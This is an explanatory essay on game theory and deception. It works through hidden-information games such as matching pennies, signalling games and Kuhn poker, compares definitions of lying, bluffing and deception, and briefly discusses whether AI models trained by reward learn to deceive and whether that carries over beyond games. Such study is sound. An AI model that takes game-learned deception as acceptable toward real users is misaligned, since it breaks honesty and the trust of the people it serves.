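# When optimal play requires deception, and whether deception learned there carries over to other settings

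## Games with hidden information and what it means for deception to be required

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do as well as on its own choices. It can show exactly when a player has to mislead others to get the best result. This rarely comes up in chess, where both players see the whole board, but in poker a player who never bluffs does worse against a good opponent than one who sometimes does. This has become a practical question because developers train AI models by rewarding them for results, sometimes in games and negotiations where misleading others improves those results, and a model that learns to mislead there might also do it elsewhere.

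Three questions need separate evidence: whether deception can occur in good play, whether good play requires it, and whether learning it in one setting changes behaviour in another. The first two need some game theory, which an example with a single coin is enough to explain.

### One coin, two players

One player, the hider, places a coin heads up or tails up, and another, the guesser, guesses which side is up. The payoffs are simple: the hider pays the guesser 1 if the guess is right, and the guesser pays the hider 1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses. If a bystander instead gave both players 1 for every right guess, it would be a common-interest game, and the hider would want to help the guesser. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that player might face. A player's environment consists of the rules, the information,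 the other players and the rewards.

The outcome depends almost entirely on what the guesser can see. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, analyze the version where the guesser sees the coin (their second player wins by mismatching, but the game is essentially the same). The guesser has four plans: always say heads, always say tails, name the side that shows, or name the other side. Naming the side that shows wins every time.

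If the hider covers the coin with a hand, the guesser has only two plans left, heads or tails, because the guess cannot depend on something out of sight. The situations "the coin lies heads up" and "the coin lies tails up" now belong to the same information set, which *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) defines as all the histories of play that give a player the same record of observations and of that player's own actions. The game now has imperfect information, meaning that a player must act without knowing something that another player knows or has done.

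A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. When the guesser can see the coin, naming the side that shows is in equilibrium with either choice by the hider, because the hider loses regardless. Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational?* that equilibrium combines the assumption that each player chooses sensibly with the far stronger assumption that the players' beliefs about one another are coordinated. The second assumption often doesn't hold for real opponents, and much of what follows depends on this.

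### Why chess needs no secrets

In a finite game where everyone sees every move, a player can find good strategies by backward induction, which starts at the end of the game. For the last decision on each possible line of play, the player picks the option that is best for whoever makes that decision, then replaces the decision with the result of that option. The player repeats this step until reaching the opening move. Backward induction never requires a random choice, because whoever moves always knows the state of the game and can take the best continuation. Apt and Simon prove that it yields an equilibrium in every finite game of this kind.

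When the game is also zero-sum and has two players, each player's equilibrium strategy is a security strategy, which guarantees that player a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A player could show this strategy to the opponent before the game without losing anything. So there is always an optimal strategy that needs neither randomness nor concealment. In chess, for example, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.

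László Kalmár clearly stated this result about wins and draws in 1928–29, and the first proof by backward induction seems to be von Neumann and Morgenstern's of 1944. Textbooks usually credit both the result and the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) went back to the German text for *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that Zermelo mostly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He based his argument on the fact that repeating a position wastes moves.

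The theorem does not supply the strategy, and a chess player may still set a trap that works only because the opponent calculates badly. But both players can see the trap on the board. If deception means leaving someone with beliefs further from the truth than another available signal would have, then it cannot occur in equilibrium in a game of perfect information, as *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) observes.

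### The covered coin

With the coin covered, no fixed choice is safe. A hider who always lays heads loses every round to a guesser who has noticed, and for any pair of fixed choices, the loser would have done better by switching. This game, matching pennies, therefore has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, which choose among actions with set probabilities. If the hider lays heads with probability *p*, a guesser who always says heads wins 2*p* − 1 per round on average, or 0.2 when *p* = 0.6. Only *p* = 1/2 gives neither guess an advantage, and by the same reasoning the guesser must say heads half the time.

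John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises the point. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value: one player can guarantee winning at least that much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more. For matching pennies the value is 0. The best probabilities need not be equal. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) gives an example in which a hider puts either one gold coin in the left hand or two in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If the hider uses the left hand with probability *y*, picking left wins *y* on average and picking right wins 2(1 − *y*). The hider wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, which happens where they are equal, at *y* = 2/3. The value is therefore 2/3 of a coin. These guarantees hold even if the opponent knows the probabilities, so the hider only has to conceal which hand holds the gold this time.

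Matching pennies requires unpredictability, which is much less than deception. A guesser who gives heads and tails even odds is right about how the hider plays, and no signal has misled them. The hider also starts with no private fact to misreport and only makes a choice. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* treats unpredictability as the only issue that matching pennies raises.

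Speech does not change this, at least in equilibrium. Suppose the hider announces, "I am going to lay heads." If the announcement carried any information, the guesser would use it to win more. The guesser's winnings are the hider's losses, so the hider would do better to make the announcement uninformative. Crawford gives this argument for zero-sum games generally. In Sobel's classification, a false announcement here is a lie but does not deceive, because it does not affect the guesser's beliefs.

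### A fact that only one player knows

Deception requires a hidden fact, so suppose the coin is tossed at random and only the hider sees how it lands. The hider is now a sender, who knows the fact, and the guesser is a receiver, who sees only the sender's signal, meaning any message or action from which the receiver might infer the fact. If both gain from a correct guess, the sender can say what the coin shows, and they collect the full reward every time.

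When players' interests conflict, even an ordinary move can reveal too much. In another of Karlin and Peres's examples, a fair coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. Only the first player sees the toss, but the second sees the first player's move before replying. If the first player makes the better move in each table, the moves reveal the toss and the first player's average payoff is 1.5. Ignoring the toss and making the same move in both tables raises that average to 2.5. The first strategy is called separating because it sends a different signal for each hidden fact, and the second is called pooling because it sends the same signal for all of them.

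Analysing games like these requires tracking what the receiver believes. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs. Each player's strategy is a best response given those beliefs and the other player's strategy. The beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule, except after signals the sender never sends, where the rule does not apply.

The coin can illustrate this, with rules that simplify an auditing example in Sobel's paper. The hider looks at the tossed coin and says "heads", which earns the hider 1, or "tails", which earns nothing. On hearing "heads", the guesser may guess at once or pay 1/4 to look at the coin first. A right guess earns the guesser 1. If the guesser looks and finds tails, the hider pays a fine of 3.

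When the coin shows heads, the hider says so and collects 1 without risk. Suppose that when it shows tails, the hider falsely says "heads" a third of the time. In six typical tosses, the hider reports all three heads as "heads", along with one of the three tails. Three in four reports of "heads" are therefore true, and by Bayes's rule the guesser who hears "heads" should believe it with probability 3/4. Guessing at once then earns 3/4 on average, and looking earns a certain 1 minus the fee of 1/4, which is also 3/4. The guesser therefore loses nothing by looking a third of the time. At that rate, a false "heads" earns the hider an average of 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, the same as an honest "tails". Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

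This is the only equilibrium. If the hider lied less often, looking would not be worth the fee, so the guesser would stop looking and the hider would profit from every lie. If the hider lied more often, the guesser would always look, and every lie would lose the hider 2. The lies are deceptive because, when the toss is tails, a false report leads the guesser to give tails a one in four chance, whereas a true report would make the guesser certain of tails.

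### Three claims that sound alike

"This game requires deception" can mean that some equilibrium involves deception, that every equilibrium does, or that every best reply to the actual opponents does. An argument for one of these claims often does not support another.

An equilibrium that contains deception shows only that deception is compatible with everyone playing well. This is a weak finding because games with signals tend to have many equilibria, sometimes a continuum of them, as Sobel showed in *Signaling Games* (2007). When messages don't directly affect payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender's messages and nobody deceives anybody, even if another equilibrium of the same game involves deception.

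A much stronger claim is that every equilibrium contains deception. This is true of the coin game with the fine and, most famously, of simple poker games. Even then, honesty does not necessarily lower a player's payoff. In the coin game, a hider who always tells the truth averages 1/2 per toss, the same as the hider in equilibrium. Always telling the truth is not stable, though, because once the guesser learns to trust the reports and stops looking, the hider could gain by lying. Karlin and Peres show that in two-player zero-sum games, however, the equilibrium strategies are precisely the ones that guarantee the value of the game. If all of a player's equilibrium strategies deceive, any honest strategy therefore guarantees that player less.

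The remaining claim concerns particular opponents, and it can be true of one and false of another. If the guesser looks with probability *a*, a false "heads" earns 1 − 3*a* on average and an honest "tails" earns 0. Against a guesser who looks one time in ten, the lie earns 0.7, so every best reply includes it. Against one who looks half the time, the lie loses 0.5, so the only best reply is to tell the truth. If the guesser looks exactly one time in three, as in equilibrium, both earn 0, so the hider can be honest without doing any worse.

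When the guesser knows how often the hider lies and responds in his own interest, a hider who lies on 30 per cent of tails averages 0.65, compared with 0.5 for an honest hider. The lying hider does better because his reports of "heads" are still just reliable enough that paying to look is not worthwhile for the guesser.

Whether optimal play requires deception also depends on the player's role. The guesser in this game knows nothing that the hider doesn't, so the guesser doesn't need to deceive, however the hider plays.

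For these reasons, the term "required deception" is best reserved for deception found in every strategy that earns the best payoff attainable against the stated opponents. The stated opponent may be an ideal one, who finds the most damaging response to any strategy, or the actual one, who may not. History has many examples of the second kind. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary as a message about their intentions. By the equilibrium argument, an enemy should ignore such a message. In Crawford's deliberately simplified account, the Germans overdefended Calais and the Allies landed in Normandy.

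### What learning by reward adds

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, the environment returns a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the model. Nothing in this procedure favours honesty unless the designer builds it into the score, so if a false "heads" scores higher on average than the truth, the model will say it more often.

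Training does not necessarily end at an equilibrium. In the coin game, if an untrained guesser rarely looks, the hider learns to lie. The guesser then learns to look, the hider learns to stop lying, and the guesser no longer has a reason to keep looking. The two can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Holeček and Lisý note that learning methods developed for a single agent often behave this way in games with hidden information, and *GARIP* (2026) shows plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors spiralling outward and never settling. Self-play would in principle reach equilibrium if every round of training produced a true best response, according to *DiffFP* (2025), but training can also stall in a local optimum or be limited by what the model can represent.

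The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises a policy (a learned strategy) for straying too far from a reference policy. Researchers measure how far play remains from equilibrium by exploitability, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the most a player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs, averaged over the players. In two-player zero-sum games, suitably regularised learning provably brings exploitability arbitrarily close to zero, but results in practice can fall short of this. In the *GARIP* experiments on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, three regularised methods with default settings had exploitabilities of 0.076, 0.30 and 0.54.

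Designers sometimes want an agent that exploits weak opponents instead of playing the equilibrium strategy. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents to exploit their mistakes. It learned to do so, even against weak opponents unlike those in the pool, without doing worse against equilibrium players. How much a trained model deceives therefore depends on its training opponents as well as on the rules. A hider trained only against guessers who never look would say "heads" on nearly every toss, though in equilibrium it would lie on only one in three tails.

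## Lying, deceiving and bluffing told apart

A hider who says "heads" when the coin shows tails lies, and the lie also deceives the guesser. Lying and deceiving often go together, but either can occur alone. Sobel defines them separately, and also defines damage, charade and bluff. Whether a message is a lie depends on its words, whether it deceives depends on the receiver's beliefs, and the other three terms involve one player's payoff or the other's.

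### Five definitions

A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes is false, whatever effect it has on the audience. Suppose a car dealer always describes a car as one grade better than it is, so that "excellent" means good and "good" means fair. Buyers who know this subtract a grade and end up with accurate beliefs, although the dealer has lied to all of them. Sobel calls this puffery. Some philosophers, such as Michael Lynch, also require that a liar intend to deceive. Sobel does not, and cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories covering every combination of whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's disbelief mattered most.

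A signal is deceptive if the sender had another one available that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Sobel makes "closer" exact. Message *m* is deceptive if there is an alternative *n*, which would have given the true state some chance, such that

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (beliefs that rule out the truth), with *p* less than 1.

In other words, sending *m* instead of *n* cuts the probability of the true state by at least as large a proportion as it cuts the probability of any false state.

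True statements can meet this test. Suppose a ball lies under the second of three cups, and a sender who has seen it tells a trusting receiver, "It isn't under the third." The receiver now splits belief evenly between the first two cups, whereas "It's under the second" would have made the receiver certain. Here *p* is 1/2, and the beliefs that rule out the truth put all the probability on the first cup. A seller does the same by answering a question about engine trouble with the fact that the car started first time this morning. Todd Rogers and colleagues call this practice paltering.

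A message does damage if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. Deception often does damage, but a receiver who would have made the same choice anyway loses nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission combines the two ideas in its guidelines, calling a practice deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and if it has a material effect, which Sobel would call damage.

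A charade is a signal that the sender would not choose if the receiver already knew the truth. The standard example is schooling in Michael Spence's model of the job market. If schooling is enough easier for able workers that only they find it worthwhile, employers can correctly infer ability from a diploma, so nobody is deceived. But if schooling teaches nothing useful, it is still a charade, because able workers would not choose it if employers already knew their ability.

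A bluff is a charade that also deceives. A lie can deceive without being a bluff when messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response. A receiver who already knew the truth would respond to every message in the same way, so the sender would have no reason to prefer one message to another, and the lie would not be a charade.

### Misled this time, but not on average

Sobel illustrates deception with two states, 0 and 1, and two messages, A and B. Suppose, for example, that a mechanic inspects cars that are equally likely to be sound (state 0) or faulty (state 1). The mechanic calls every faulty car "faulty" (message B), but calls half of the sound cars "sound" (message A) and the other half "faulty".

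Of four typical cars, two are faulty and two are sound. The mechanic calls both faulty cars and one of the sound cars "faulty". A customer who knows the mechanic's habits and hears "faulty" should give the car a 1/3 chance of being sound. If the mechanic had said "sound", that chance would have been 1. So calling a sound car "faulty" is both a lie and deceptive.

Now take the average over all four cars. Three times out of four the customer thinks the car has a 1/3 chance of being sound, and once the customer is certain that it is:

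3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

This is exactly what the customer believed before the mechanic spoke, whatever the mechanic's habits were. Multiplying the probability of a message by the probability the receiver assigns to a state after hearing it gives the probability that the message and the state occur together. Adding these products over all the messages gives the original probability of the state. A sender can therefore mislead a well-informed receiver on particular occasions, but cannot on average shift that receiver's beliefs in a chosen direction.

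The customer even gains by listening. A guess made without the mechanic is right half the time, while believing whatever the mechanic says makes the customer right about three cars in four. An honest mechanic would be better still, but Sobel points out that a rational receiver can prefer messages known to mislead sometimes over messages that carry no information.

### If everyone expects it

Since the customer knows how often the mechanic lies, one might conclude that the mechanic is not deceiving the customer. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, take deception to mean inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They argue that in equilibrium a receiver has allowed for the sender's motives, so the receiver's beliefs may be imprecise but are not false. They give bluffing in poker as an example of exploiting an imprecise belief.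 For them, deception requires a credulous receiver, who takes statements at their accepted meaning.

The objection is most persuasive when every would-be deceiver always sends the misleading signal. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a fictional example with numbers. A firefly approaching a patch of forest expects a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. If all mates and all predators flash, and the prey have adapted to this, a flash should change those probabilities to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Even a predator's flash therefore doubles the probability that the prey assigns to a predator being there.

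Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the awkward conclusion that the predator is sneaky but is not deceiving anyone. In their view, a deceptive signal must mislead, meaning it must leave the receiver's beliefs less accurate than before, and a receiver who learns that the patch is not empty has more accurate beliefs.

The mechanic still misleads the customer when the car is sound. Because the mechanic calls only half of the sound cars faulty, the word "faulty" is evidence of a fault, and it lowers the customer's belief that the car is sound from 1/2 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis discuss a signal that causes the same drop, and they call the receiver clearly misled even though the receiver's response takes the sender's strategy into account.

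A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a starker case. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. Someone who claims to be good then has a 49/51 chance, or about 96 per cent, of being good. An evil liar who makes this claim lowers the listener's estimate that the speaker is evil from 51 per cent to about 4, although the listener has reasoned correctly. The claim also raises the probability that the speaker is an evil liar from 2 per cent to about 4. Whether the listener is better informed depends on whether they care about evil in general or evil liars in particular.

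Sobel replies that the objection that equilibrium excludes deception depends on defining deception as producing beliefs that are irrational given what the receiver knows. A receiver can be right about how often a sender lies and still not know whether a particular message is a lie. The sender does know, and can use that advantage to leave the receiver further from the truth than another message would have. Sobel therefore compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, and gives no special status to what the receiver believed beforehand.

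The two benchmarks give different results for the three cups. "It isn't under the third" raises the receiver's belief in the right cup from 1/3 to 1/2, so Fallis and Lewis would not call it misleading. Sobel would call it deceptive because the sender could have named the cup. For the fireflies, Sobel's answer depends on the predator's other options. If it could only stay dark instead, the flash is not deceptive, because darkness would suggest an empty patch. If it also has a distinctive flash that would reveal what it is, imitating a mate is deceptive.

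Using prior beliefs as the benchmark is also difficult because it requires a way to measure accuracy. Another commenter on the essay imagines someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker should now give south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. Measured only by the probability given to the truth, which has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, the seeker is better informed, yet the seeker will walk directly away from the object. The Brier score, which adds the squared errors for all four directions, rises from 0.75 to 0.89, so by that measure the seeker is worse informed. Fallis and Lewis don't take a side between these measures. Sobel doesn't need a measure of accuracy here, because "north" would have given north a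 probability of 2/3, which makes "south" deceptive.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* offers a different solution by separating what a signal means from how it changes the odds. Following Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, it takes the meaning from situations where sender and receiver want to understand each other. Fireflies flash to find mates, so the flash means "mate", and it still means that when a predator copies it, however well the prey have adapted. Fallis and Lewis later changed their verdict on mimicry, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they give an account of signal meaning on which the mimic does mislead and deceive. *Deception as Mimicry* goes further and treats deception itself as a kind of mimicry.

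A definition of deception can also be too broad. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to theories that identify deception by its effects, without reference to intention, because they class some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### Intentions and public strategies

The traditional definition in philosophy requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. This is hard to apply to a machine unless belief and intention can be inferred from its behaviour. Ward and co-authors proposed a way to do this using structural causal games, which are diagrams with arrows showing which chance events and decisions in a game influence which others. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and applies it to a small war game.

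A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. A second player, the target, sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, but would be attacked and earn 1 if it honestly retreated.

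Under the definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second's decision.
- The second agent has a false belief in the proposition.
- The first agent does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes something if it acts as it would after observing that the thing was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. The target holds off, as it would after seeing that the signaller was strong, so it "believes" the signaller is strong. To test for intention, suppose the target were certain not to attack. A weak signaller would then retreat and earn 3, so it must be defending to prevent the attack. The weak signaller therefore deceives the target.

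But the target gives the signaller a 90 per cent chance of being strong both before and after the move, so by the standard in Fallis and Lewis's first paper, the move has not misled it. Sobel's definition gives the same result as Ward's here, but for a different reason: the target would have learned the truth if the signaller had retreated.

Another approach defines deception by the sender's benefit rather than the sender's intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) classes a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and the action actually or potentially benefits the sender. This definition avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions. It also separates deception from hallucination, where a model produces false output but gains nothing from anyone's response. Fallis and Lewis also require a benefit to the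 sender, to exclude signals that mislead only by accident. Sobel's formal definition has no such requirement, so it allows a sender to deceive someone without gaining from it.

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) instead define deception as behaving one way until the opponent comes to expect it, then switching to profit from that expectation. By their definition, a player who follows a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows is not deceiving anyone, because randomising only makes the player unpredictable. They measure the value of deception by how much more it earns than the best announced strategy.

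This makes good sense in the games Ahmadi and colleagues study, where players choose actions but hold no private information, as in matching pennies. It is less convincing when they extend it to bluffing in poker, because a poker player also holds cards, and a bet can mislead an opponent about those cards even when the opponent knows the betting strategy. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) uses a definition that suits such games better, calling deception "purposeful" when it arises within equilibrium play because influencing the opponent's beliefs improves the deceiver's result.

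### One poker bluff, several verdicts

Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one. The player always bets with a strong hand, bets with one weak hand in three, and otherwise checks, which means not betting. The opponent knows all this. The proportions are the same as in the coin game with the fine, so after a bet the opponent should think the hand is weak with probability 1/4. After a check, the opponent would know it was weak.

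| Definition | Does a bet with a weak hand deceive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel | Yes | A check would have revealed the truth |
| Fallis and Lewis | Yes | Belief in a weak hand falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the bettor profits |
| Sahbane and colleagues | If the opponent folds | Folding is what the opponent would do after seeing a strong hand |
| *AI Deception* | If the opponent folds | The fold benefits the bettor |
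| Kartik and colleagues | No | The opponent's belief is imprecise, not false |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | No | The bettor follows a fixed strategy that the opponent knows |

If the player bet with every weak hand, a bet would leave the opponent's belief at 1/2, so Fallis and Lewis would change their answer. Sobel's answer would stay the same, as long as the opponent would still take a check as a sign of weakness.

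Whether poker requires deception therefore depends partly on the definition. Any equilibrium with bluffs like these contains deception by Sobel's definition, whereas a player who announces and plays an equilibrium strategy never deceives by Ahmadi and colleagues' definition. Sobel's definition is more useful for studying what a player learns to do with private information, because it identifies when the player knows the truth and gains by keeping someone else from learning it.

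Studies use the word "bluff" differently. Sobel's poker player bluffs without lying, because a bet has no accepted meaning in words. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) has language models announce their next moves in a game. It defines a bluff as an announced attack that never comes, and a "backstab" as an attack after a promise of peace. Both would be bluffs in a looser sense, but they misstate what the player will do, while the poker player misleads others about a fact that already exists.

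### Is a permitted bluff dishonest?

A poker player who bluffs is fairly easy to defend, because a bet is not a statement and everyone at the table has agreed to a game in which players sometimes bet on weak hands. Deception in the card game Bluff is harder to defend, because players make false statements. A player puts cards face down and claims they are of a certain rank, and the opponent can let the claim pass or challenge it. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this game to study language models because a deceptive move in it is a definite false claim about hidden cards, so identifying deception does not require arguing about framing or omission.

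A false claim in Bluff is a lie by Sobel's definition. He acknowledges that most irony is too, yet people don't usually think an ironic speaker dishonest. Augustine, who seems to have thought lying always wrong, did not count false statements made in jest as lies. A false claim in Bluff can be defended on similar grounds. Both players know that the usual expectation of truth is suspended, so the speaker isn't inviting the opponent to rely on the claim.

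How far this defence reaches depends on why one thinks people ought to tell the truth. *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics* contrasts two philosophers. David Lewis, and game theorists after him, hold that truthful signalling follows from shared interests. Opponents in a zero-sum game share no interests, so on this view a false claim violates little. John Searle holds that asserting something commits the speaker to its truth, whatever the interests involved. A follower of Searle can still excuse the card player, but only by arguing that a claim made in Bluff is not a genuine assertion.

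Neither defence applies to lies that people expect but haven't agreed to. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes a business executive who wondered, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" The mechanic's customer knows about the lying too, but came for an honest opinion and gets a less reliable one. In Bluff, both players chose a game that includes false claims.

A game's rules can allow a deceptive move without excusing it. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who plays badly to lure an opponent into betting and then plays well. Missing a shot breaks no rule of pool. But the opponent agreed to play for money because of a false belief about the shark's skill, so that agreement can hardly excuse the deception that produced it. A poker player's opponent, by contrast, knew when joining the game that bluffing was part of it.

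Rewards in training usually don't depend on whether a false claim is a bluff or a lie. A model that plays Bluff for points earns them when a false claim succeeds, and would also earn them if the listener had never agreed to play.

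## Why optimal betting with hidden cards includes bluffs

The poker player in the last section bet every strong hand and one weak hand in three. Those proportions are optimal in one of the smallest betting games with hidden cards, and a player who bluffs more or less often wins less against a good opponent.

### A game with one bet

Two players each put a 1-chip ante into the pot. One of them, the bettor, then receives a hand that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1 more chip. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip and comparing hands. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for any ante, bet and chance of a winning hand. Real poker sometimes comes close to this game, as when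 a five-card stud player showing 5, 6, 7 and 8 against a pair of kings wins only if the one hidden card is a 4 or a 9.

A winning hand should always bet, because checking it wins 1 chip and betting it wins at least 1. The difficult decision is what to do with a losing hand. Checking loses 1. Betting wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 2 if the caller calls, so against someone who calls with probability *c*, a bluff earns

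(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 1 − 3*c*.

Bluffing with a losing hand has an expected result of −1, the same as checking, when the caller calls with probability *c* = 2/3. If the caller calls less often, the bettor should bluff with every losing hand, and if more often, the bettor should never bluff.

The caller loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against a winner, so if a fraction *x* of bets are bluffs, calling earns 2*x* − 2(1 − *x*) = 4*x* − 2. This equals −1, the same as folding, when *x* = 1/4, or one bluff for every three bets with a winner. Because winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor must bluff with a third of the losing hands.

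At these frequencies, neither player can gain by changing strategy. With a losing hand, the bettor loses 1 chip on average whether they bluff or check. With a winning hand, the bettor wins 2 chips when the caller calls, which happens two-thirds of the time, and 1 chip otherwise, for an average of 5/3. The two hands are equally likely, so the bettor gains an average of (5/3 − 1)/2 = 1/3 of a chip per game.

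The bluffs themselves earn no more than checking would. Their benefit comes through the winning hands, because a caller who knows that some bets are bluffs has to pay to see the others. The bettor's average winnings with the two extreme strategies show how much this matters:

| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

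A caller who knows that the bettor never bluffs will fold to every bet, and one who knows that the bettor always bluffs will call every time. Either way, the bettor averages 0. A bettor who bluffs with a fraction *b* of losing hands is guaranteed an average of only the smaller of *b* and (1 − *b*)/2. This guaranteed average is 0.1 for a bettor who bluffs with a tenth of losing hands and 0.25 for one who bluffs with half of them. It is highest when *b* is 1/3, where both expressions equal 1/3.

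So the bettor must bluff against an opponent who finds the most damaging reply, but not against one who calls every bet. Never bluffing earns 1/2 against an opponent who always calls, which is more than the game's equilibrium value.

Larger bets call for more bluffing. With an ante of 1 and a bet of 2, the bettor should bluff with half of the losing hands. With a bet of 10, the bettor should bluff with five in six of them, the caller should call one bet in six, and the game is worth 5/6 of a chip to the bettor. The bet size must not depend on the hand, though. Ferguson and Ferguson cite unpublished work by Cutler showing that a caller can safely exploit a bettor who bets less than the maximum.

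Further rounds of betting help the bettor too. Suppose the chance of a winner is only one in three and each bet equals the pot. The game is worth nothing to the bettor with one round of betting, but half a chip with two. In the two-round game, the bettor starts a bluff with 5/8 of losing hands and, if the caller calls, bets again with 2/5 of those. The 2/5 would be the same if winners were much rarer because, as Ferguson and Ferguson point out, the chance of a winner affects only the decision to start bluffing.

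### Kuhn's three cards

In the one-bet game, only one player has a hidden card. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, describes a game in which both players have one. Each player antes 1 chip and draws a card from a deck of three, now usually called Jack, Queen and King. The first player bets 1 chip or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player may bet or pass. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If both players pass, the higher card wins the antes.

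Some choices are easy. Nobody should fold a King or call with a Jack. For the rest, Kuhn found every optimal strategy. The second player has only one:

- With a King, bet after a pass and call after a bet.
- With a Queen, pass after a pass and call a bet one time in three.
- With a Jack, bet after a pass one time in three and fold to any bet.

The first player has an optimal strategy for each probability *g* of opening with a bet when holding a King. In each one, the first player opens with a bet on a Jack with probability *g*/3. With a Queen, the first player always passes at first, then calls with probability *g*/3 + 1/3 if the second player bets. With any of these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against optimal play. Kuhn suggests that this loss comes from having to act first.

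The same arithmetic explains why the second player bluffs with one Jack in three. A first player who passes with a Queen and then faces a bet knows that the opponent holds a Jack or a King. Calling and folding are equally good if one in four of these bets is made with a Jack, which happens when the second player bets every King and a third of the Jacks.

When *g* is 0, the first player never bets a Jack and still gets the full value of the game. The second player has to bluff to get full value. Kuhn's payoff table implies that a second player who never bets a Jack can guarantee nothing better than a loss of 1/18 per hand, while optimal play would guarantee a gain of 1/18.

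The need to bluff also depends on the stakes. Kuhn solved the game for other bet sizes, and neither player needs to bluff once the bet is at least twice the ante. Suppose the ante is 1, the bet is 2 and the second player holds a Jack. The first player has passed, as optimal play at this bet size requires with every card, so is equally likely to hold a Queen or a King. Even if the first player always folds a Queen, a bluff wins 1 half the time and loses 3 to a King the other half. The average is −1, the same as passing. In the one-bet game, larger bets called for more bluffs because the caller could never hold a hand that was sure to win.

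### What makes a bluff necessary

The games that require bluffs have four features in common. One player has private information, the players' interests conflict, the signal directly affects payoffs (a bet puts a chip at risk), and the receiver's best reply depends on the hidden fact (a caller wants to call weaker hands and fold to stronger ones). Without private information, as in matching pennies, a player only needs to be unpredictable. Players who share an interest can show their cards, and an opponent with no decision left to make cannot be bluffed.

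Because a bet changes the payoffs, a caller cannot ignore it the way a receiver can ignore a message that has no effect on payoffs. If the caller called every bet regardless of what it meant, the bettor would bet only winning hands, and the caller would then do better by considering what a bet meant.

Sobel gives a similar condition for two-player zero-sum games. A sender who plays a mixed strategy in equilibrium is nearly always bluffing, as long as the receiver would act differently if they knew the sender's actual choice and the receiver's action affects the sender's payoff. His further claim that bluffs do not arise in equilibria without mixing seems too strong. If the bettor in the one-bet game holds a winner 80 per cent of the time, the solution is for the bettor to bet every hand and the caller to fold every time. Neither player randomises, but each bet on a loser still misleads the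 caller, who would have taken a check as a sign of weakness.

The four features do not guarantee that a game requires bluffs. Kuhn's game has all four when the bet is twice the ante, yet honest betting is optimal. The features identify games worth checking, but whether a game requires bluffs depends on its payoffs.

#### Feints

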